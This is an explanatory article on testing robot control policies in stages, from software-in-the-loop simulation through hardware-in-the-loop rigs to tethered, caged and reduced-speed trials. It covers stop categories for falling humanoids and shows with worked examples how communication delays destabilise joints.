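# Hardware-in-the-loop and staged physical testing of robots between simulation and deployment

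## What stages lie between a simulator and a robot working near people?

Many robots that walk, carry and grasp run programs trained in simulation, and their makers usually test them in stages before they work near people. The early stages need only computers. Later ones add the robot's own processor and electronics, then its whole body, first on a hoist and then behind a fence. In the last stage, the robot does real work at reduced speed. Each stage replaces something simulated with something real, so it can expose faults that earlier stages could not, though failures usually have worse consequences.

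The learned program, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motion commands. The plant is what the policy controls, which here means the robot's body and its surroundings, whether real or simulated. For example, a policy might control a two-legged robot, about as tall as an adult, that picks up plastic bins in a warehouse and carries them to a conveyor. Digit, made by the American firm Agility Robotics, is a real robot of this kind. Agility used simulation software from the chipmaker NVIDIA to develop Digit's whole-body control, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*.

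The policy and the plant form a control loop. Perhaps fifty times a second, the bin robot's policy reads the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the position of the bin, and sends a target to each motor. The motors turn, the feet push on the floor, the body moves, and the sensors pick up the new state. When the plant is in state x, the sensors h give readings o = h(x) + noise, the policy π gives commands u = π(o), and the physics f of the body, bin and floor gives the next state x′ = f(x, u).

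The policy usually stays fixed once training is over. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), who took a neural-network controller for a small satellite from simulation to orbit, point out in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a trained network of this kind typically gives the same output for the same input. The feedback loop between the policy and the robot is hard to predict. If a foot lands a centimetre short, it changes the next reading, which changes the next command, and ten steps later the robot may be in a posture it never encountered in training.

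For that reason, a test of behaviour has to be closed-loop, meaning that the simulated surroundings respond to what the robot does. In an open-loop test, engineers replay recorded data instead. The European Union's rules for approving driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, draw the same distinction. If engineers replayed a sensor log to the bin robot's software, they would learn that the software runs and what it would command, but not whether the robot would have stayed on its feet, because the log doesn't change in response to the commands. Hobbs and colleagues complain that traditional spacecraft testing often stops at this kind of replay.

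### Why a policy can succeed in simulation and fail on a body

A simulator approximates f and h, and a policy can come to depend on errors in those approximations. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) sorts the differences between simulation and reality into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

For a walking robot, the worst simulation errors tend to occur where the feet meet the ground. Small errors in the modelled stiffness, friction or shape of the ground change the forces on the foot and the timing of the gait. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), this can destabilise a policy that otherwise works. Real floors also vary with moisture, texture and wear, while most simulators hold them constant. The robot wears too, so after six months of carrying bins, its gears and soles no longer quite match the measurements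 engineers used to build the model.

Motors also cause trouble because simulators often treat them as perfect sources of torque. A real motor has a torque limit, responds late and heats up. *VIRAL* (2025), a study of humanoids that walk and handle objects, reports that models capture some leg motors fairly well but often miss friction, backlash (play between gear teeth), heat-related power limits and sensor noise in robot hands. This suggests that the bin robot's grip is likely to transfer worse than its walk.

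Delay matters more for a robot that can fall. If we treat the bin robot as a single mass 0.9 metres above its ankles, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(0.9/9.8) ≈ 0.3 seconds. An extra 20 milliseconds between sensor reading and motor command lets the lean grow by about 7 per cent before the robot reacts, and an extra 100 milliseconds by about 39 per cent. A simulator that waits for each command before advancing time won't show this growth at all.

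*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, observes that tests on the real robot in real surroundings expose both a simulation's assumptions and faults in how the hardware fits together. These tests also put a heavy machine in motion under a policy that nobody has yet seen control a physical robot. The stages between simulation and these tests let engineers find some of the same faults more cheaply.

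### The stages

In software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, the robot's production software runs on an ordinary computer against a simulation of the physical system it controls. Because the bin robot exists only as a model at this stage, engineers can drop, trip or overload it as often as they like. In a sim-to-sim check, also done at this early stage, engineers take a policy trained in one simulator and run it in another before it reaches a robot. A policy that fails in the second simulator may have relied on a quirk of the first.

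Processor-in-the-loop testing (PIL) moves the software onto the robot's own processor, while a simulator emulates everything else, including the motors. Hardware-in-the-loop testing (HIL) adds some of the robot's other real electronics, which run in real time against a simulated plant. For the bin robot, these might be the boards that drive the leg motors. The boards receive electrical signals like those from real sensors, and the simulator calculates how the leg would have responded. Because the boards run in real time, the simulator must too, which limits how detailed the simulated body can be.

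The whole robot moves in the next stages. In a tethered trial, a hoist, gantry or harness can catch the robot if it falls. In a caged trial, the robot stands unsupported, and a fence, wall or interlocked door (one that stops the robot when opened) keeps people out of its reach. In a reduced-speed pilot, the robot begins real work with its speed capped below its normal limit. The pilot may take place in a work cell, which is a bounded area of a work site that is closed to people, or in a space the robot shares with people.

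| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | Production software | Processor timing, electronics, body, warehouse | Nobody |
| PIL | Software and the robot's own processor | Sensors, motors, body, warehouse | Nobody |
| HIL | Software, processor and some other electronics | The rest of the robot, and the warehouse | Bench staff, if live circuits or real motors are part of the set-up |
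| Tethered trial | The whole robot, the floor and gravity, with a hoist to limit falls | Usually nothing physical; staff may stage the task | Test staff within reach of the limbs or under the hoist |
| Caged trial | The whole robot, free to fall, with real bins | People, if dummies or artificial signals stand in for them | Anyone who enters the enclosure, for example to recover a fallen robot |
| Reduced-speed pilot | Robot, site and work | Nothing | Technicians, and any workers who share the space |

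Developers run far fewer tests as they move from simulation to real hardware. Before their satellite controller flew, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of tests in a simple simulator, ten PIL tests and eight HIL tests. They skipped a stage in their own framework, in which robot arms or low-friction platforms mimic a spacecraft's motion, mainly because their trials did not involve sensing and perception. Robot firms can likewise merge, repeat or skip stages. Developers can also return to simulation after a failure on hardware. If the failure reveals something the simulator lacked, they improve the model and retrain the policy.

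### What "hardware-in-the-loop" can mean

Engineers developed HIL to test embedded controllers, the small computers built into larger machines. According to the historical overview *Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* (2022), aerospace used it first, for flight control and missile guidance, and car makers have applied it to their electronic control units since the 1990s. In 1993, *Hardware-in-the Loop Simulation as a Standard Approach for Development* still described it as something that "may become a standard tool". A distant ancestor is a flight trainer from about 1910, a real aeroplane pivoted on the ground and facing the wind, with the pilot as the controller under test.

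That last example comes from *Review of Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation and Its Prospects in the Automotive Area* (2006), by Fathy, Filipi and colleagues. They noted that definitions of HIL already varied, and used a broad one in which real copies of some subsystems run inside a closed-loop simulation of the rest. This definition covers their laboratory rig, in which a six-litre diesel engine drove a simulated truck. They preferred the name "controller-in-the-loop" for the narrower case where only the control unit is real.

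Definitions of hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing still vary. Under the EU vehicle rules, an HIL test requires the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem, running its final software, with its inputs and outputs connected to a simulation. The rules use a separate term, "vehicle-in-the-loop", for a real vehicle in partly virtual surroundings. An amendment to those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change either definition. NVIDIA's *Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Fundamentals*, a training course for robot developers, applies the term HIL to any real sensor, actuator or computer joined to a simulator. One of its examples, checking that the software fits in the robot's memory, needs only PIL under the definitions above.

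Drone researchers have used "hardware-in-the-loop" (HIL) for nearly the opposite arrangement. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a real drone flew at over 10 metres per second while a simulator supplied the depth images that its camera would have seen. The drone completed every run both in this set-up and in fully real flight, but its lap times were 16 to 23 per cent longer in fully real flight. Because HIL can refer to testing a circuit board on a bench or flying a racing drone that could injure a bystander, a claim that a robot has "passed HIL" means little until its maker lists which parts were real.

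### Risks, gates and safety functions

No stage removes all danger, and the risk that remains after the tests and protective measures so far is called residual risk. The idea comes from general machine safety, where the base standard, ISO 12100 (International Organization for Standardization, 2010), sets out a hierarchy of measures, starting with designing the hazard out, then guarding against what is left, then adding complementary protection. For the bin robot, that might mean lighter arms, a fence and an emergency stop button. A technician who steps inside the fence to pick up a dropped bin still faces some residual risk.

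Retiring a risk means gathering enough evidence, or adding enough protection, that the risk no longer blocks the next stage. This may hold only under certain conditions. For example, a fence may retire the risk that the bin robot falls on a passer-by, but the full risk returns when the fence is removed.

A gate is the decision point between two stages, with criteria that the robot must meet to pass. Hobbs and colleagues attach such criteria to every phase of their framework. To move on from tethered trials, for example, a robot might have to run for a certain number of hours without a fall. Choosing that number is partly a statistical question.

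A robot's safety functions matter more at a gate than the rest of what it does. A safety function is separate from the task, and its failure would directly raise the risk of injury. Stopping when a person is near is one example. The bin robot fails at a safety function if it keeps walking towards someone who has stepped into its path, but only at its task if it puts a bin on the wrong conveyor. Makers often give safety functions to a safety controller, a dedicated computer that carries them out independently of the policy, because engineers can inspect its short, fixed set of rules far more thoroughly than they can inspect a neural network.

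Digit has a controller of this kind on board. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, it can intervene when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The company did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and it has kept its deployed robots inside work cells. It says it wants the next generation to achieve what the industry calls cooperative safety, where a robot shares a space with people at a safe distance without barriers.

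### Stopping a robot that can fall

A safety controller's simplest action is to stop the machine, but even this is difficult on a two-legged robot. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from the company's robot arm manual, summarises the kinds of stop defined in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards, but wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for stopping in the event of danger.

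For an arm on a fixed base, a category 0 stop is usually a good choice because it cuts power to the motors while the mass stays anchored to the floor. A walking humanoid that loses power can no longer catch itself, and the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop, as Nathan Bivans, technology chief of the safety firm FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. His firm has an interest in selling alternatives, but the physics is not disputed. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 defines the robots it covers as those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

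In the same single-mass model, with stiff legs, the bin robot would fall from a two-degree lean to the floor in about 1.4 seconds. A real robot would probably fall faster, because its knees fold when their motors lose power. Cutting the power also doesn't guarantee that a robot stays still. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, written for a legged robot, warn that its legs do not lock when the power is off and that it can still slide on slopes, stairs or slippery floors.

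A category 1 stop gives the bin robot time to put down its raised foot, take any further steps its momentum requires and settle into a posture that holds without power. If it simply halted upright, it would fall when it lost power. The manoeuvre also takes time and floor space, and the robot may still be moving towards the person the stop is meant to protect.

A controlled stop depends on working motors, sensors, battery and balance control, but a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. If the policy is at fault, a stop that relies on the same policy may also fail. Engineers trust a Category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately, on other machines because it depends on almost nothing.

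Agility met a version of this problem with its humanoid robot Digit. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but found that this created a new hazard, because the robot would fall if communication with the controller broke down. It later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when communication is lost. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors are meant to keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over.

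The right way to stop the robot therefore depends on the stage of testing. When the robot is on a hoist, engineers can cut the power at any moment because the harness takes the weight. When it is behind a fence, cutting the power may wreck the robot but should not injure anyone. When a person is standing a metre away, the controlled stop has to work, even when the robot is mid-stride and carrying a loaded bin.

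## What can be found before any hardware is connected?

Software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing can expose faults in a trained policy, in the code around it and in how the two work together. Many of these faults are simple, such as two joints in the wrong order or an angle given in degrees instead of radians. Such a mistake wastes a few minutes in simulation, but on a real robot it could drive a leg into its end stop within a second of power-up.

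### How a software-in-the-loop test works

The test starts when engineers export the trained policy from its training framework to a file that the robot's own software can load. The file may contain more than the neural network. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kilograms, to perform a Japanese festival dance. Each exported file also contained eleven settings, including the stiffness and damping of every joint and the dance's starting pose.

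Engineers then load the file into the production software, which runs other code alongside the policy. A state estimator combines joint and motion sensor readings to estimate the body's tilt and movement. Filters smooth noisy signals, and limits clip commands that would push a joint too far or too hard. Mode-switching code selects the active controller. In *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), this code takes the drone through start-up, climb and hover before the policy takes over, and returns it to hover if the operator intervenes or the flight goes wrong.

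The robot's software should run unchanged in simulation, because testing a simplified copy could miss faults in the real code. Engineers replace only the layer that reads the sensors and drives the motors, and connect a simulator in its place. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for training humanoids, built at NVIDIA, that uses the same core code to run a policy in simulation and on the robot, changing only the source of the readings.

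One cycle of the test goes like this for the bin robot. The simulator calculates what the sensors would read, including noise. The production code estimates the body's state, arranges the numbers in the order the policy expects and passes them on. The policy returns one number for each joint, which the code converts into a target angle. For the Booster T1 humanoid, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, use q\* = q₀ + 0.25a, where q₀ is the joint's angle when the robot stands and a is the policy's output. A servo turns the target into a torque, typically

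τ = k_p(q\* − q) − k_d q̇

where q is the joint's actual angle, q̇ is its speed, and k_p and k_d are its stiffness and damping. The simulator applies the torque and moves the body forward by a small step. In Booster Lab, the step is 5 milliseconds, and four steps pass before the policy acts again. Real servos can be faster. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid whose policy sets targets 50 times a second while its servos correct the joints 500 times a second.

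Engineers repeat this cycle through whole scenarios. The bin robot might stand up from a crouch, walk to a shelf, lift a bin and then receive a stop command in mid-stride. Engineers can also cut off a sensor or shove the robot at the worst moment. Because the simulator holds the robot's true position and speed, they can measure the state estimator's errors at every instant, which is hard on a real robot without motion-capture cameras.

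Random scenarios can include combinations that nobody thought to script, but their results can vary more between runs. Zhao and colleagues tested a G1 walking policy with random speed commands and found that its average error in forward speed had a standard deviation of 0.019 metres per second across 50-second runs. They needed 500-second runs to reduce this to 0.003. A fixed 50-second script gave steadier results, so developers using it would find out sooner whether a new version of the software was worse than the last.

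### Faults that show up in simulation

Zhao and colleagues say that researchers who move a policy by hand from one program to another often introduce silent bugs, such as mismatched joint orders, wrongly rebuilt histories of readings, and wrong scaling of the policy's output. They recommend a few checks that take minutes: moving every joint to its limits, comparing the left and right sides of the body, and sending an output of zero, which should leave the robot standing still.

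| Fault | What the simulated robot may do | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped joints | Move the wrong joint, and perhaps fall at the first step | Move one joint at a time |
| Reversed joint axis | Lean further when it should straighten up | Compare mirrored left and right movements |
| Wrong units or scaling | Make movements far too small or too large | Command a known angle and measure the result |
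| Wrong history of readings | React late or oscillate | Feed in a known sequence and inspect what the code stored |
| Observation that no sensor supplies | Fail to start, or act on a blank value | Build the policy's input only from signals on the real robot |
| Bad start-up or handover | Lurch or sag when the policy takes over | Start from several different poses |

Software can catch some of these faults before a simulation starts. *Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a tool for robot-learning experiments, compares descriptions of what the policy expects and what the simulator supplies. It flags missing observations and outputs of the wrong size. A check on size alone would miss swapped values for a pair of knees, though, because each knee is still one number.

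Developers can easily make the mistake of giving a policy observations that the real robot can't measure, since a simulator can supply the body's exact speed or the shape of the ground ahead. They often use this information on purpose to train a "teacher" policy, then train a "student" to imitate it using only realistic sensor readings. The student is usually less accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the teacher's error in forward speed was 0.070 metres per second, while two student designs had errors of 0.097 and 0.116.

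A quantity that the robot can estimate only poorly is a harder case. Shehata's G1 estimated its own position, and the estimate slowly drifted. The policy had trained with random noise that averaged zero, so it relied on the estimate and followed it sideways. Shehata retrained it with errors that also drifted. The old policy had completed the dance only on a foam mat with someone steadying it, while the new one danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds. The floors differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the size of the improvement. But the new policy had scored lower in simulation, at 35.4 against 40.3, so choosing by that score would have kept the worse policy. This is one reason to judge a policy by criteria other than the reward it trained on.

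Start-up faults can have simple mechanical causes. When Shehata's software took over from the G1's factory controller, it first held the robot's standing pose with a forward ankle stiffness of 80, and the robot slowly collapsed. A stiffness of at least 150 worked. If a body of mass m has its centre of mass at height h above the ankles, gravity's toppling torque grows by about mgh per radian of lean, and the ankles' combined stiffness must exceed this. For a mass of 35 kilograms, if h is 0.7 metres, mgh = 35 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 240 newton-metres per radian, or 120 per ankle. A simulator with roughly the right masses should therefore show the same collapse.

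The most instructive fault in Shehata's project was in the exported file. Some newly exported policies made the robot tremble, veer and fall, although they had performed very well in simulation and the software reported no error. Training frameworks randomly vary properties such as joint stiffness so that the policy learns to cope with differences between robots. Shehata found that the framework had written these randomised values to the file, so the real motors received the wrong settings even though the neural network was fine.

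Shehata replayed exported policies in the physics engine MuJoCo through the robot's own software, yet reports that the corrupted files failed only on the physical robot. A SIL test could miss such a fault if the simulated motors use their own correct settings and ignore those in the file. Shehata later wrote a program that detects a corrupted file without running the robot.

### Running the policy in a second simulator

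A sim-to-sim check, which runs a policy in a second simulator, may reveal that the policy relies on a quirk of the simulator it was trained in. More tests in the original simulator won't reveal this. Sun and colleagues use the check to confirm that the control logic still works, to see how a policy performs under different physics, and to find biases peculiar to one simulator. They transfer the drone's control package to the second simulator along with the policy.

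Disagreement between two simulators is informative because both approximate the same physical world. When the bin robot's foot lands, one physics engine may let the sole sink slightly into the floor, which pushes back like a stiff spring, while another may calculate the force needed to prevent any overlap. If the robot walks in one simulator and falls in the other, its success depends on something the two engines model differently, and at least one of them must model it inaccurately.

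Agreement is weaker evidence because the simulators may share the same mistakes. Engineers usually give both the same masses and motor strengths, and often the same hard floor. If the bin robot's real arms are a kilogram heavier than the model's, the policy can pass in both simulators and the robot can still topple. Shehata's G1 reliably fell on foam flooring, whichever version of the policy it ran. Shehata had never varied the floor's softness in training, and a second simulator with a hard floor would not have exposed the problem.

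A failure in the second simulator can also be a false alarm. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein (2026) points out that engineers work hard to tune friction, delay and motor settings to match a real robot, and that settings tuned for one simulator may not suit another. Engineers therefore need to find the cause of the failure before they retrain the policy.

A pass-or-fail result also hides differences in how well policies move. Zhao and colleagues trained two policies to dance, one with an extra penalty that encouraged smooth movements. Both worked on the real G1, but the motors audibly oscillated under the policy trained without the penalty. In MuJoCo, that policy had higher joint acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The researchers also found that policies which consistently broke joint limits in the training simulator reliably failed to transfer to the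 second one, so they corrected these policies before the check.

Chen and colleagues used two sim-to-sim checks on the Booster T1. They trained a policy to follow speed and turning commands, replayed it in MuJoCo, and then ran it in another simulator, Webots, with the robot model and software interface they used for deployment. On the real robot, the policy walked at up to 1 metre per second and ran at up to 2. It also stayed upright when hit by a 10-kilogram ball released from a height of 1.3 metres.

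Chen and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or how many policies failed in either simulator, so we can't tell from their results how much the checks contributed. They compared the robot's hip and knee movements with those in MuJoCo, at 0.6 and 2 metres per second, and found similar patterns. They had measured the real motors' torque and speed limits and used the resulting model for both training and validation. This probably helped the policy to transfer, but validation could have missed a mistake in those measurements because it used the same model as training.

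*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports a much starker disagreement between simulators. Kim tested GR00T N1.6, a three-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After further training on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks that runs in MuJoCo, the model succeeded in 97.65 per cent of trials there, though the paper doesn't state the number of trials. Kim then ran the same saved version of the model on 68 pick-and-place scenarios in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. It failed all 68, including 20 with ordinary objects, lighting and placement. A conventional scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios.

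Kim changed much more than the physics engine, so the engine may not explain the failures. The paper at one point describes the environment, camera and starting conditions as fixed, but its discussion lists differences in rendering, object shapes, camera placement and workspace layout. In all 68 failures, the gripper closed without touching the object, so simulated contact played no part. This suggests the model had trouble finding or reaching the object.

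There may also have been an interface fault. The model takes images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but Kim describes only one screen-capture camera in the Isaac Sim set-up. Kim argues that the scripted controller's perfect score rules out a fault in the test software. The score shows that the tasks were possible, but a scripted controller probably doesn't depend on the images, so it could succeed even if the model was receiving the wrong ones.

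Whatever the cause, a near-perfect score in one simulator did not predict performance in a different simulated scene. Kim also gave each policy a "Confidence Score" out of 100 that combined success, speed and collisions. GR00T scored 49 without picking up any objects, because it finished quickly and hit nothing.

### How well simulated results predict real ones

Simulation seems to predict results better for robots on a fixed base than for humanoids. *RESET* (2026) recreated the object layout from each real trial in simulation and ran the same control program there. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95 per cent of 80 trials on one fixed-base robot, and in 90 per cent on another. Much of the 95 per cent agreement could be due to chance, because that robot succeeded in 91 per cent of real trials and 97 per cent of simulated ones. Two unrelated sets of outcomes with those success rates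 would match about 89 per cent of the time.

In the same study, a Unitree G1 succeeded in 84 per cent of simulated trials but only 13 of 40 real ones. Its body shifted whenever its arms moved, and the program did not correct for this.

Simulated scores may be more useful for shortlisting control programs than for choosing the best one. *HuGo* (2026) took the three programs with the highest simulated success on each task and ran each one 15 times on a real G1. The best programs for two tasks succeeded 14 and 10 times, close to their simulated rates, but not every shortlisted program transferred equally well.

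In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) used a simple two-dimensional simulator to screen policies for a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. They wanted to check that each policy behaved sensibly before it could damage the robot or make a trial unsafe. They calibrated the simulator's response to speed commands using logs of a person driving the real robot, and copied the layout of the real arena.

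The researchers compared five training methods and tested each in 250 simulated trials, 50 for each of five training runs. They shifted the robot's starting position by up to 20 centimetres and its heading by up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Each trial ended when the robot reached the goal, hit something or 50 seconds had passed. They then ran ten real trials for each method.

DexDICE, the proposed method, reached the goal in all ten real trials and never came too close to an obstacle. The other four methods succeeded in six to eight trials and all spent some time within the unsafe distance. The one that succeeded only six times clipped and collided with obstacles. Seo and colleagues don't tabulate the simulator's scores or give a pass mark, so it is unclear whether the simulation had predicted those collisions. A screen like this should catch a policy that drives straight at a wall,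 but it is less reliable for one that passes obstacles with a few centimetres to spare, because a small error in the simulated motion can make a collision look like a near miss.

### What these tests cannot see

A simulation on an ordinary computer does not reproduce the robot's real timing, which has to be tested with the robot's own processor and electronics. It also lacks the robot's data buses, the shared wiring that carries messages between the computer, sensors and motor boards. In a SIL test, a command usually passes from one program to another on the same machine. On the bin robot, it travels down a cable, where electrical noise may corrupt it or other messages may delay it.

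Heat and wear build up over periods much longer than most simulated trials. Unless engineers have modelled motor temperature, a simulated knee is as strong after an hour of lifting bins as in the first minute. Small errors also accumulate over long runs. Shehata's final policies completed 99.7 per cent of their ten-second training episodes in simulation. When the real robot danced for 9.7 minutes using one of these policies, it didn't fall, but it finished about 1.5 metres behind where it had started.

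Contact is the other large gap in simulation. A simulator includes only the surfaces and objects that someone has put into it, so it can leave out the way real bins flex, stick together and shed their labels onto the floor. Engineers can add such effects once they know about them, but measuring them usually requires a real robot, and the measurements may not cover the moments that matter.

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator using recordings from a real Digit robot. Policies retrained in the corrected simulator failed on the robot in the same ways as the original policy. The method needed recordings of the robot moving through the states where simulation and reality differed, but the original policy had not worked well enough to produce them.

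## What does putting the robot's real computer and electronics in the loop reveal?

A walking policy that works well on an office computer can make the robot fall because one message arrived late. Engineers look for such faults with processor-in-the-loop (PIL) and hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests, which run the production software on the robot's own computer in real time. Most of the faults these tests reveal involve timing and communication. When the rig includes real motors or motor boards, the tests can also show where these parts differ from their datasheets.

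### How engineers build a test rig

A rig starts with the robot's computer and its firmware, the low-level program that reads the sensors and exchanges messages with the motors. Engineers should load the exact program that will run on the robot, since a test version might have different timing.

A second computer simulates the body and its surroundings, and it must run in real time. If the simulated physics advances in steps of 5 milliseconds, every step, not just the average one, must take less than 5 milliseconds to calculate. If one step in a thousand takes 9 milliseconds, the robot's software gets a late reading that no real sensor would have sent, and engineers can waste a day searching the robot for a fault that is in the test rig.

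*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many ordinary simulators pause until the policy outputs an action, so computation time doesn't affect the simulated robot. On a hardware-in-the-loop rig, the simulation keeps running while the policy computes, so a falling robot continues to fall.

Emulators sit between the two computers. A sensor emulator turns the simulated body's motion into the bytes a real sensor would send. A motor emulator accepts a command in the real motor's format, calculates the torque, and returns an angle and a speed after a realistic delay.

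Menlo, which develops the open-source humanoid Asimov, describes such a rig in *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026). MuJoCo produces raw accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and the robot's unmodified firmware uses them to calculate which way is down. Giving the firmware the exact answer from the simulator would have left that calculation untested.

Menlo's rig leaves out the physical wiring. According to Menlo's *Understanding Your Simulation Environment*, motor messages travel over a virtual bus inside Linux, through the same software interface the robot uses. Menlo calls the set-up processor-in-the-loop but doesn't say whether the firmware runs on the robot's own board. If it runs on an ordinary Linux machine, the test is closer to software-in-the-loop (SIL), though its messages are unusually realistic.

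Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, plans to test more real hardware on the bench. A job advert for its next humanoid, the V5, describes racks of real electronics with emulated motors, joint-angle sensors and communications. Whenever engineers changed the firmware, an automated system would load the new version onto the racks and run the tests. The advert gives no results.

### One control cycle, message by message

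Asimov's legs have twelve motors. The firmware updates the sensor and motor data 200 times a second, and the policy runs 50 times a second. An earlier version of Menlo's documentation specifies a CAN bus running at 1 megabit per second. CAN, which comes from the car industry, is a pair of wires shared by many devices, and only one message can travel on it at a time. A cycle on a rig for such legs might go like this:

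1. The simulator finishes a 5-millisecond step, and the emulated motion sensor offers new readings. The firmware collects them and estimates the direction of gravity.
2. The firmware asks the first hip motor for its angle and speed. A message of about 120 bits occupies the bus for 0.12 milliseconds.
3. The motor emulator waits for as long as a real motor would, perhaps 0.4 milliseconds, and sends a reply of similar length.
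4. The firmware repeats the exchange with the other eleven motors, finishing at the ankles.
5. In every fourth cycle, the policy receives 45 numbers: three each for the body's rotation, the direction of gravity and the commanded velocity, and twelve each for joint angles, joint speeds and its own previous output. It returns twelve new numbers, which the firmware converts into target angles.
6. The firmware sends the targets to the motors. The emulator calculates the torques and passes them to the simulator for the next step.

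One exchange with a motor takes about 0.12 + 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.64 milliseconds. If all twelve motors share one bus and the firmware waits for each reply, a full round takes 7.7 milliseconds, which is longer than the 5-millisecond cycle. The first hip reading is 7 milliseconds old when the last ankle reading arrives. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) gives 6 to 9 milliseconds for the same gap.

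Firmware can save time by sending the next request before the previous reply has arrived, but replies may then arrive out of order. A faster bus also saves time. The two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026) uses a bus called EtherCAT, and its commands and replies made the round trip in about 0.65 milliseconds, fast enough to update the controller 1,000 times a second.

### Why a few milliseconds matter

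A joint that shakes f times a second completes one cycle in 1/f seconds. If a correction arrives τ seconds late, it is late by a fraction f × τ of that cycle. Engineers express the fraction as an angle, called phase lag:

phase lag in degrees = 360 × f × τ

A 2-millisecond delay adds 360 × 20 × 0.002 = 14.4 degrees of phase lag at 20 hertz (cycles per second), and a 5-millisecond delay adds 18 degrees at 10 hertz. When the lag reaches 180 degrees, a push meant to oppose the motion arrives half a cycle late and reinforces it.

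| Delay | Lag at 2 Hz | Lag at 10 Hz | Lag at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 1.4° | 7.2° | 14.4° |
| 5 ms | 3.6° | 18° | 36° |
| 8 ms | 5.8° | 28.8° | 57.6° |
| 20 ms | 14.4° | 72° | 144° |

Trouble starts well before 180 degrees, because a delay also weakens damping. Suppose a joint has inertia I, and a controller pulls it towards its target with stiffness k and damping b. How quickly it settles depends on the damping ratio, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define for a mass on a spring. For a joint, it is

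ζ = b / (2√(kI))

The joint returns to its target without overshooting when the damping ratio ζ is above 1, but when ζ is below 1 it is underdamped and swings past the target before settling.

If the controller's angle reading is τ seconds old, the joint has since moved by about τ times its speed. The controller therefore pulls towards the target for slightly too long, which has the same effect as reducing the damping from b to b − kτ, where k is the controller's stiffness. This lowers the damping ratio by about πfτ, where f is the joint's natural frequency. For a 10-hertz joint and a 5-millisecond delay, the reduction is about 0.16.

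A well-damped joint can tolerate this. If ζ drops from 0.7 to 0.54, each swing past the target grows from about 5 to 13 per cent of the size of the last, and the joint still settles quickly. A lightly damped joint whose ζ drops from 0.3 to 0.14 visibly shakes, because each swing is then about 64 per cent of the size of the last, up from 37. A delay of roughly 10 milliseconds would cancel that joint's damping completely, and the shaking would never die away.

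The servo inside each motor usually avoids the bus delay because it reads the motor's angle locally. The policy makes similar corrections, but it uses older readings that arrive over the bus, and each of its commands stays in force for a fiftieth of a second. Filtering the readings can make this worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that low-pass filters, which smooth out rapid changes, add their own phase lag and don't reduce jitter, the variation in delay between messages.

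How much delay a robot can tolerate depends heavily on its task. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes simulations of a humanoid controlled by a distant computer. It could balance with a constant delay of up to 40 milliseconds, but it could walk only with a delay of up to 3 milliseconds. When the robot itself handled the fastest corrections, the limits rose to 90 milliseconds for balancing and 25 for walking.

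Two policies for the same robot can differ just as much. *LoComposition* (2026) compared the simulated gaits of two policies for a four-legged robot. One policy had all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, while the other always kept at least one foot down. With 20 milliseconds of added delay, the bouncier policy's velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47, and the steadier one's from 0.19 to 0.26. The bouncier policy had handled harder terrain in simulation but did worse on the real robot.

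An arm bolted to a table can tolerate more delay because it can't fall. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 milliseconds for the policy's calculation. Raising the calculation time to 60 milliseconds made the arm jittery, and it performed much worse.

### Menlo's shaking legs

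Menlo's first policy made the real legs oscillate violently as soon as it started. The company's engineers eventually traced this to one problem in the simulated joints and another on the CAN bus.

Menlo's *Deep Dive* traces the fault to the simulation's stiffness and damping settings, which made the simulated joints underdamped. The policy learned corrections that suited those joints. The real motor controllers worked properly, but on the robot the policy's corrections overshot, and each overshoot set off a larger correction. Menlo compared the policy's output with an underdamped system's response to a sudden knock and reports that the two matched.

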